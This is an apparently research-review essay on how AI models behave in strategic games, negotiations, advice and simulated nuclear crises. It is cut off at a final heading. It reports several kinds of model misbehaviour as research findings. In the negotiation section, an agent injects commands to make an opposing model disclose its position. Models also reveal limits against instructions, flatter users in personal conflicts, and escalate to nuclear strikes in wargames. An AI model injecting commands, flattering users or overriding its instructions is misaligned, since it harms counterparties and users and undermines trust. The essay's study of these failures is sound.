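People also adjust to AI opponents, sometimes on mistaken assumptions. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-person beauty contest for £3. Their average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0, the equilibrium move, rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the AI models.

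Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize. But both models, early versions from before 2024, had chosen 50.

The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any guess below 50 wins when both opponents say 50. A student who said 0 would have made the average 33 and the target 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. In other games, overestimating an opponent could be harmful. A negotiator who believes the other side's AI has found a perfect strategy might concede for no reason.

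Part of the change may have come from practice, since every student faced people first and the models later. In one of the four sessions, students also played the three-person game against people before any other game. Without that session, the difference in average guesses fell from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of guesses of zero still rose, from 5.6% to 16.7%.

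In *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, Di Cagno and Lin (2025) ran a four-stage beauty contest in which some players could consult an advisor built on ChatGPT and level-k theory. People who competed against advised players overestimated what the AI could do and reasoned more deeply themselves. How much the advice improved players' reasoning depended on their cognitive reflection test scores.

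An AI advisor may therefore change how people play the game it is advising on. If players lower their average guess from 29 to 23 because they think their rivals have AI help, the winning number falls from about 19 to about 15. An advisor that learned from older experiments would then guess too high.

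## Does AI advice help people negotiate?

There is little evidence so far that AI advice helps a negotiator win more from an opponent, though a neutral AI go-between has made both sides happier with deals they had already struck. A useful advisor has to work out what the other side wants, use that to get a better deal, and persuade its user to act on the advice. In recent experiments, models were good at identifying what the other side wanted but bad at using it to get better deals. People often ignored or changed the advice, and sometimes followed bad advice.

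### Selling a car

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model negotiate the sale of a car. The buyer and seller had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and the trade-in allowance for the buyer's old car. The researchers gave each side random private preferences and used them to score deals for that side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

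In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with instructions to use it as leverage. The table shows average scores for the main model, Qwen3-235B, across 100 negotiations in each condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
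| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. The scores appear to leave out failed negotiations, which became more common. If a failure counts as 0 for both sides, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's hardly changes. In a repeat with another model, DeepSeek-R1, failures did not become more common, and the buyer gained 0.070 while the seller lost 0.016.

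The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the lists. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than 70% of the priorities they had named, though sellers reached that level more slowly. Before either side made an offer, one buyer correctly noted that the seller wanted a high price and cared little about the trade-in allowance, so it could push for a better allowance.

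To find out how this knowledge affected the models' offers, Cosentino and colleagues measured two things each time a model changed its offer. Concession is how far the offer moved towards the model's estimate of what the other side wanted. Own gain is how far the offer moved in the model's own favour, averaged over its highest-priority terms.

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in allowance, and believes the buyer wants a low price and quick delivery. Each term runs from 0 to 1. If the seller only cuts the price by 0.2, its concession is 0.2 and its own gain is (−0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.1. If it instead speeds up delivery by 0.3 and raises the price by 0.2, its concession is 0.3 and its own gain is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. The higher price doesn't reduce the concession, because the concession measure counts only moves towards the other side.

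A good negotiator gives up things that matter little to them in return for things that matter more, as in the delivery example. But when the models made concessions, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers who had a list of the buyer's wishes seem to have treated it as a list of things to give away.

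Sellers also gave way on terms such as the type of car and the interior. When the two sides wanted different options, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred car or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, within about $1,000.

Across 123 sales of a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side named and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. First offers sway people too, so an advisor with the same weakness would not protect its user from an aggressive first offer.

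The researchers then tried to fix the problem with a template. Before each offer, both models had to name something to give, something to ask for in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed pairs, failures rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no closer to the point where neither side could gain without hurting the other. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied with a package that also made sense on its own but reversed the buyer's, offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

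The instructions told both sides that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having, which may have made the models too soft. The study also had no human negotiators for comparison, and newer models may bargain better.

### Selling a house

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people negotiate the price of a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit. People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. Model buyers typically opened at $225,000, the seller's floor, and the typical final price ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, depending on the model.

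A buyer who opens at $225,000 and pays $225,000 has captured the whole $10,000 at stake, though Shah and colleagues see the low opening offer as a failure to judge how much room there was to bargain. The seller, played by the same model, performed worse. Some models playing the seller even revealed their lowest acceptable price early on, against their instructions.

Six versions of the sale that varied each side's alternatives and time pressure provide better evidence of a problem. Given background information about the house, GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4.1-nano at or near $235,000. An advisor that expects the same price whoever has the stronger position would be dangerous in a real negotiation. All four models were small ones from OpenAI, though, so the study doesn't support its broader claim that bargaining fails to improve with better models.

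Models and people may bargain differently even when they gain about the same amount. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a multiplayer bargaining experiment in which groups of people and groups of models achieved similar total gains. The models made conservative offers that others usually accepted, while people gave away less and had more offers refused.

### Should a negotiator be warm or dominant?

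A model's style depends partly on its instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, then negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over a chair, a rental or a job. The format copied Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which computer programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

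The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Warm agents reached more deals and left their opponents more satisfied. In the rental and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more overall. But they got less from each deal they reached. Dominant agents got more from each deal but reduced the total value the two sides created. They were not significantly more or less likely to reach a deal.

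The best style therefore depends on how bad it is to end without a deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and earns 50 points from each, while a cold one reaches a deal 60% of the time and earns 60. If ending without a deal earns nothing, the warm agent averages 40 points and the cold one 36. If the negotiator can fall back on an alternative worth 30 points, the cold agent does better, averaging 48 points to the warm one's 46.

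The agent that captured the most value for itself slipped commands into the conversation that made the other model reveal its bargaining position, then held out for better terms. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. Those commands would not work on a human diplomat, so a good record against other models can be a poor guide to how an advisor will do against people.

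The agent with the best all-round results followed instructions to work out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before it started talking. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed. Such preparation is standard advice in negotiation courses, and a person can do it without a model.

The entrants wrote their own instructions, so warm instructions may also have differed from cold ones in other ways. However, people and models gave broadly similar ratings to the agents they dealt with, which suggests that warmth may appeal to human opponents too.

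### Advisor, coach or delegate

Good advice is no use to a negotiator who doesn't take it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested this with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and didn't know the others' values. Each group played three games of nine turns, with a different kind of help available in each:

- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, edit or ignore.
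- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate moved for the player, who could not veto its choice.

All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline the help on any turn.

When asked which they would want in another game, 44% of players chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach. The rest wanted no AI. One player who preferred the advisor liked still having "full control".

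Only the delegate seemed to raise the groups' results. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI captured 54% of the greatest possible gain from trade. Groups with access to the delegate captured about 8 percentage points more, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the advisor.

The evidence for the delegate is weak. If it made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear 3.3% of the time (p = 0.033). But Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of help, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. After they corrected for this, p rose to 0.100, above the usual limit of 0.05. The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. Players used the delegate for only about half of their proposals, yet their groups did slightly better than the 59.5% captured by groups in which the model played all three seats.

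Zhu and colleagues attribute the advisor's failure to what they call a human filter. Players didn't use the advisor at all for 45% of their proposals. When they did ask for a recommendation, they changed it 29% of the time, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of its users changed their proposal after hearing its comments, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their original answer 96% of the time.

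However, the filter is not a full explanation. AI-assisted proposals led to almost the same number of accepted trades in advisor and delegate games, and those trades were about equally valuable. The larger difference was in trades that players proposed unaided, which created a combined gain of 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in advisor games. The delegate's good offers may have encouraged better offers from everyone else. The best bargainers may also have preferred to make their own proposals when the only alternative was giving up control.

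The design also put the advisor and the coach at a disadvantage. Players had only 60 seconds for a proposal, and the model took about 10 seconds to respond, so players with the advisor or coach had to read the response and decide in the time left. The instructions didn't mention that the model played better than people, so players had little reason to defer to it.

### Trusting bad advice

A strategist who does defer to a model faces a different risk, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it in a security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

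In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which was wrong about half the time, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

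In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated that about 8% of cadets and 18% of civilians would follow wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds analyzed is about what one would expect if the analysis included rounds where participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

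Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the system or analyst had been extensively tested, while the civilians made no such distinction. This suggests that a model's track record can help trained users decide when to trust it. But a negotiator who hears that the other side is bluffing can't check that advice against anything as visible as an aircraft's wing and tail.

An advisor can also mislead its user by being too agreeable. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean anything from endorsing false claims to accepting a user's framing of a situation without question. Accepting the framing is the bigger danger in a negotiation, because the model may hear only the user's account of the dispute.

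*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong in a personal conflict. The test used only posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, the models told the poster that they were not at fault.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or a more critical one. People who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. The agreeable model's answers were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view.

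The study covered personal quarrels and measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Still, a negotiator most needs to hear the other side's view. In 2015, Greece's government expected its creditors to back down. A government in that position would be better served by an advisor that argued the creditors' case. If users rate such an advisor lower than a flattering one, companies that train models on user ratings will tend to produce models that flatter.

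### A go-between after the deal

A model can also work for both sides. In 1985 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed that after two parties reach a deal, a neutral expert should look for ways to improve it. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tried this with a language model in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. An information fiduciary is a third party that receives each side's secrets and must not use them against the side that shared them.

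The experiment had 344 participants negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half the experiment, the pair's own deal was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a new agreement, which replaced their original deal only if both accepted.

Raiffa's timing makes honesty safer. A buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch should hide this while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could then demand more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can reveal the deadline, and the seller may also want a quick sale.

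Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs that completed this part of the study. The price stayed the same in 73 of the proposals. The model mostly added terms that people had left out, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Participants who had used the go-between rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the others.

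The comparison group had no interview, so some of this satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed. High acceptance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some people may have approved the proposal because a confident, neutral-sounding model had written it, which would be a form of automation bias. Yang and Nyarko did not score the agreements or check whether the new terms proved useful later.

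Even so, the go-between avoids two of the problems above. It doesn't have to outbargain anyone, and its users need only compare two complete agreements instead of deciding what to do with advice on every turn.

### How much does this resemble politics?

Some political negotiations are a lot like the car sale. Officials who divide a budget, set tariffs on a list of goods or share out ministries in a coalition know which issues they can trade and can often say which matter most to them. A model might help them find swaps they had missed.

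Most political conflicts are messier than the car experiment. The sellers received an accurate list of the buyer's priorities, while a government has to infer its opponent's priorities and may rely on false ones that the opponent planted. The ten terms also stayed the same throughout the experiment, and a deal was final once both sides accepted it, whereas the rules of a political conflict can change.

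The failures in these experiments are more informative than the successes. If a model can't use an accurate list to get a better price for a car, it will probably struggle more when it has only a guess about what a rival government wants. But a model that improves the sale of a web domain may be of little use in peace talks. Governments that sign a deal usually have to bargain again, so a secret revealed to the go-between could still be dangerous after the deal. They would also have to agree on whose model to trust.

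The benefits of delegating to a model may not carry over from the chip game to politics either. Zhu and colleagues point out that small, even trades can build trust, which has no value in a short game between strangers but may matter a great deal between neighbouring countries. Watering down the model's offer could therefore be sensible in politics even if it is a mistake in the game. Ministers also have good reason to want a veto, because they have to answer for the result. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the model act unless its user objects within a set time, but they have not tested this.

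None of these experiments gave an AI advisor to one human negotiator, withheld it from the opponent and measured who got the better deal. A government would want to see the results of such a test before using an AI advisor.

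## What do AI models do in simulated international crises?

AI models that play national leaders in simulated crises often escalate, sometimes to nuclear weapons. How far they go depends heavily on the goals and rules that researchers give them, and the studies so far can't separate these causes. Models that advise on a wide range of crises almost never recommend using nuclear weapons, but they often change their answer when asked the same question again.

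### What armed forces use models for

The clearest public evidence comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff access to a version of Google's Gemini. It has since added ChatGPT and Grok (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). About 3 million military and civilian workers are getting access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and more than 2 million people used the site in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

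Much of this work is routine. DefenseScoop describes the military version of ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administrative tasks, such as filling out travel forms.

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on its classified networks. The deals left out Anthropic, whose Claude was already on those networks, because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It was unclear at the time when the new models would become available there (Obis, 2026, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*).

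Other projects come closer to strategy. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts for such systems. One of them, Thunderforge, is supposed to draft operations plans and test courses of action in automated wargames, starting with the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The department's January 2026 AI strategy also includes an "Agent Network" for campaign planning, battle management and decision support, according to Fudan University. These descriptions don't show how much commanders rely on the systems. Britain has also tried out language models for military training and intelligence work.

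### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, and none had calmed the crisis by the end. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices.

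*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study since then. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. In the signal, the model announced what it would do, but its action didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

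The models chose from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They saw a description of each option but not its score, which was between −95 and 1,000. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the scores, and a 5-point lead in territory won the game. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

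The table shows how many games each model won against the other two.

| | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it usually did more than it had announced. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time because it held back while its opponents took territory.

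GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by almost 4 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, which Claude interpreted as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 made a limited nuclear strike on the last turn, reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover".

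This is sound textbook reasoning about a final round, when the opponent has no chance to retaliate. But Payne also used different scenarios for the deadline games. In one, each side read that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another, that the other wanted to overthrow its government. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to those dangers as well as to the deadline, as Payne partly acknowledges.

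### Did the threats backfire?

The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). After 27% of them, the opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73% includes opponents who carried on as before, so it doesn't show that most threats provoked escalation.

Payne also doesn't report how often opponents eased off when nobody had threatened them. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the threats helped (if it was 10%, for example) or made things worse (if it was 40%).

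The finding that credibility sped up conflict is weaker still. It rests mainly on one game between two copies of Claude, which had good reason to believe each other's threats. They reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Two copies of Gemini trusted each other much less and reached the nuclear level on turn 1. These games don't suggest a link between credibility and faster escalation, and three games would be too few to establish one.

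No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 options involved one, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did in about 7% of their choices.

The rules may explain much of this. Suppose B launches an all-out conventional attack, which scores 100. If A replies with a major conventional operation, which scores 80, the gap is 20. If A proposes a ceasefire, which scores −15, the gap is 115 and A loses far more territory. The instructions also discouraged backing down. In one scenario, allies had warned that they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader did so.

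The game also gave players little reason to avoid nuclear war. It ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Otherwise, a side could destroy its opponent's capital and win. Never conceding may therefore have been close to the best response under the game's written rules. If so, a model that never conceded was a good textbook strategist, but it would be a dangerous advisor in a real crisis, where millions of people could die.

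### What does the 95% figure count?

Accounts of Payne's study often say that 95% of the games went nuclear, but they differ on what this means. Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games and at least one side did in every game. It also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives the same figure for tactical use, but gives 95% rather than 100% for games with nuclear signalling by at least one side.

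The 95% figure is an upper limit on the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons, and it probably overstates actual use. Payne counts any action with a score of 450 or more as tactical use, because 450 is the score for a limited nuclear strike. But a threat to destroy major cities scores 850 and a final nuclear warning scores 950, so a model could pass 450 without using a nuclear weapon.

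Reporting the share of games with nuclear use also makes it sound more common than it was. An average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two sides. If a model had only a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, nuclear use would still occur in about 47% of games. Out of roughly 650 choices, Payne counts 28 actions at 450 or above that the opponent had a later turn to respond to. There were others on the final turns of games.

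All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical nuclear strikes in the other.

### From leader to adviser

Governments are more likely to use a model as an adviser than as a leader. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments won't let models make these decisions, partly because an enemy could manipulate the data a model receives. But it warns that AI may make people more likely to choose war.

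*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in something closer to this role. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and the models recommended a course of action for a real nuclear-armed country. The options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked each model every question five times.

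No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Jensen and colleagues asked about single decisions, without an opponent to beat or territory to win.

The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who ask the same model the same question could therefore arrive at a meeting with opposite recommendations. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models but also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model isn't necessarily a cautious one.

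The models gave different advice to different countries. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference could be prejudice or a sensible reflection of the countries' policies. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

A model can give far more extreme advice if the question leaves out the downsides. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise one of two countries in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and the other country could not retaliate. In one version, the model's side held 55% of the resource and its opponent 10%, so that side would win without a nuclear strike.

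GPT-5.2 and three other models still recommended a strike in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The instructions didn't mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win. Touchent also presented the problem as an academic game, because some models refused to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons. The results are therefore better evidence of how models play a game than of what they would tell a president.

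But they do show that some models won't bring up a missing downside themselves. Claude Sonnet recommended a strike in 1 of the 13 runs where it raised moral concerns on its own, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

### Goals, texts and menus

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the models' goals are the cause. The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. Their models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

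In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so luck could explain the difference. If half of such games ended in nuclear use regardless of Red's goal, three games in a row would avoid it one time in eight. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the free-form moves and the lack of set goals, and they say they don't know which mattered. But free-form moves did not prevent nuclear use once Red had its goal, so the goal is the more likely cause.

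If they are right, that is only partly reassuring. A model that stays calm without a goal is of limited use to a government, which asks for advice because it wants something. The danger is that the government will state only part of what it wants. "Settle the dispute on our terms" leaves out the wish to keep the country's cities standing, which a human general would take for granted. This again leaves the payoff table incomplete, and the model may treat it as complete.

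Panda and Reddie suggest a different cause. Models learn about nuclear strategy from public texts, which cover threats and resolve at length but rarely cover how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public record would learn about the threats but miss those doubts.

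This is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it. It fits well with one of League and Dawson's own observations. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have been repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

Touchent's models ranged from never recommending a strike to always recommending one. Training text alone can't easily explain this range, since AI companies probably train on much the same public writing about nuclear strategy. Later stages of training may account for some of it. In Rivera's study, the model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback, a process that rewards a model for the answers people prefer. Payne suspects that such training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat, but notes that nobody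 outside OpenAI can confirm this.

The list of options may also affect what models choose. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to some of their crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time. They often proposed combinations, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve. Across all the study's topics, the researchers could match most of these proposals to an option the same model usually chose. Of the 12 they couldn't match, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the model's usual answer and four were more forceful. This suggests that a fixed list pushes models slightly towards escalation, but not nearly enough to explain Payne's results.

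These explanations could all be true at once. A goal could make winning matter, training text could present threats as the way to win, and a short list of moves could leave out the compromise. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the type of moves separately. This fairly small experiment would test two of the three causes.

### Can instructions reduce escalation?

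Simple instructions can make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's simulation with a small model, Mistral 7B, playing all eight countries. Before each decision, the model had to write private notes on how to reduce the risk of escalation. This cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.4 to 2.8.

Lowering the model's temperature, or randomness, cut the score by up to 48%. Asking the model for notes on how to balance goals against risks cut it by 28%. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. Making the model apply the idea of de-escalation to its own situation seems to have helped much more than telling it what scholars have found.

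Elbaum and Panter's experiment can't support their conclusion that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in one starting scenario, ten times for each instruction. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that surrendered everything would have scored very well.

All eight countries also received the same instruction to avoid escalation. A real government can instruct only its own model, and its opponent may take advantage of the restraint. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved much as a model with such an instruction might, and lost every time. The instruction changes a model's preferences but doesn't help it judge when restraint is safe.

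An unrelated instruction can also push a model the other way. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write its analysis in English, it recommended the unnecessary strike in 93% of runs, up from 40%. When the same English prompt asked for the analysis in Japanese, it recommended the strike in 37% of runs. A ministry could change the advice it gets in a crisis by adding a harmless-looking line to its standard instructions.

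### Compared with people

Most of these studies had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in American graduate programmes. The students had played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action for its country or organisation from lists of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and lists.

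In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random guessing would achieve with lists of that length. Part of the fall occurred because the wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, had only one round.

The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and said little about how an adversary might think. Payne's models, by contrast, wrote at length about credibility and resolve. But Payne asked them to assess their opponent's credibility on every turn, which may explain much of the difference.

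Cooperative language did not mean mild actions. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as the students generally did. In Drinkall's 90 simulated conflicts, three older models also became more willing to harm civilians as the fighting went on. An official who judges a model's advice by its tone could therefore miss how aggressive the advice is.

Several of the models' mistakes resemble those people make in crises. Claude mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness, much as the American side in Millennium Challenge failed to react when its opponent rehearsed an attack in plain view. In both cases, the opponent's past behaviour made the danger seem small.

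Payne's models also mistook accidents for deliberate attacks, an error that Robert Jervis described in human leaders. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted them to consider doing so.

The models' suspicion was more reasonable than it looks. Suppose an opponent deliberately does more than it announced on 30% of turns, and has an accident on 10% of the rest. Accidents then cause 7 of every 37 surprises, or about 19%, so a player who assumes that every surprise is deliberate will be right about four times out of five. Claiming that a surprise was an accident wouldn't help much, because a player who had escalated on purpose could say the same. Human leaders face this problem too. Like the models, they can back up such a claim by pulling back troops, and the models occasionally did return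 their forces to where they had started.

The models' refusal to concede looks less human. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, and Tsipras accepted a bailout he had campaigned against. But people might also have refused to concede under Payne's rules, and the only way to find out is to have them play the same game.

Some of the models' instability has no close human equivalent. People change their minds and disagree with one another, but a general who advises a nuclear threat in the morning is unlikely to advise doing nothing in the afternoon if the facts are the same. A president who knows that a general is always aggressive can allow for it, but it is much harder to allow for a model whose advice can change from one run to the next, or with the wording of the prompt or the language it reasons in.

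## How could a realistic evaluation expose these failures?

A realistic evaluation would give an AI advisor a messy case file instead of a payoff table, then test its advice against real events or human opponents. It would need many more cases than most studies have used. It would also have to prevent models from recalling the answer, or from behaving better because they recognise a test.

### Why solved games aren't enough

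In a test made of solved games, the question states who the players are, what they want and what they may do. A real advisor has to find these things out, and many of the failures in earlier sections began at that stage. In the Greek crisis, an analyst who knew how much the creditors would lose from a crash could work out their best reply in one line. The hard part was judging whether that loss was closer to 10 or to 0.5. A test that gives the figure can't show whether a model would have found it.

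Suppose an advisor writes down the right game in 40% of disputes and solves 90% of its games correctly. It then reaches a sound answer this way in 36% of disputes. Learning to solve every game correctly would raise that share only to 40%, while learning instead to write down the right game in 60% of disputes would raise it to 54%. A solved-game test would detect only the first improvement, even though the second is larger.

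Researchers still have a good reason to use games with fixed rules. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted the games by how much freedom the players have and how much the adjudicator has in deciding what each move achieves. In Diplomacy, players can say anything to each other, but fixed rules settle every battle. The paper suggests that such games are popular as benchmarks partly because they are easy to score and repeat, but that their fixed rules limit how far the results apply elsewhere.

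### A test for each assumption

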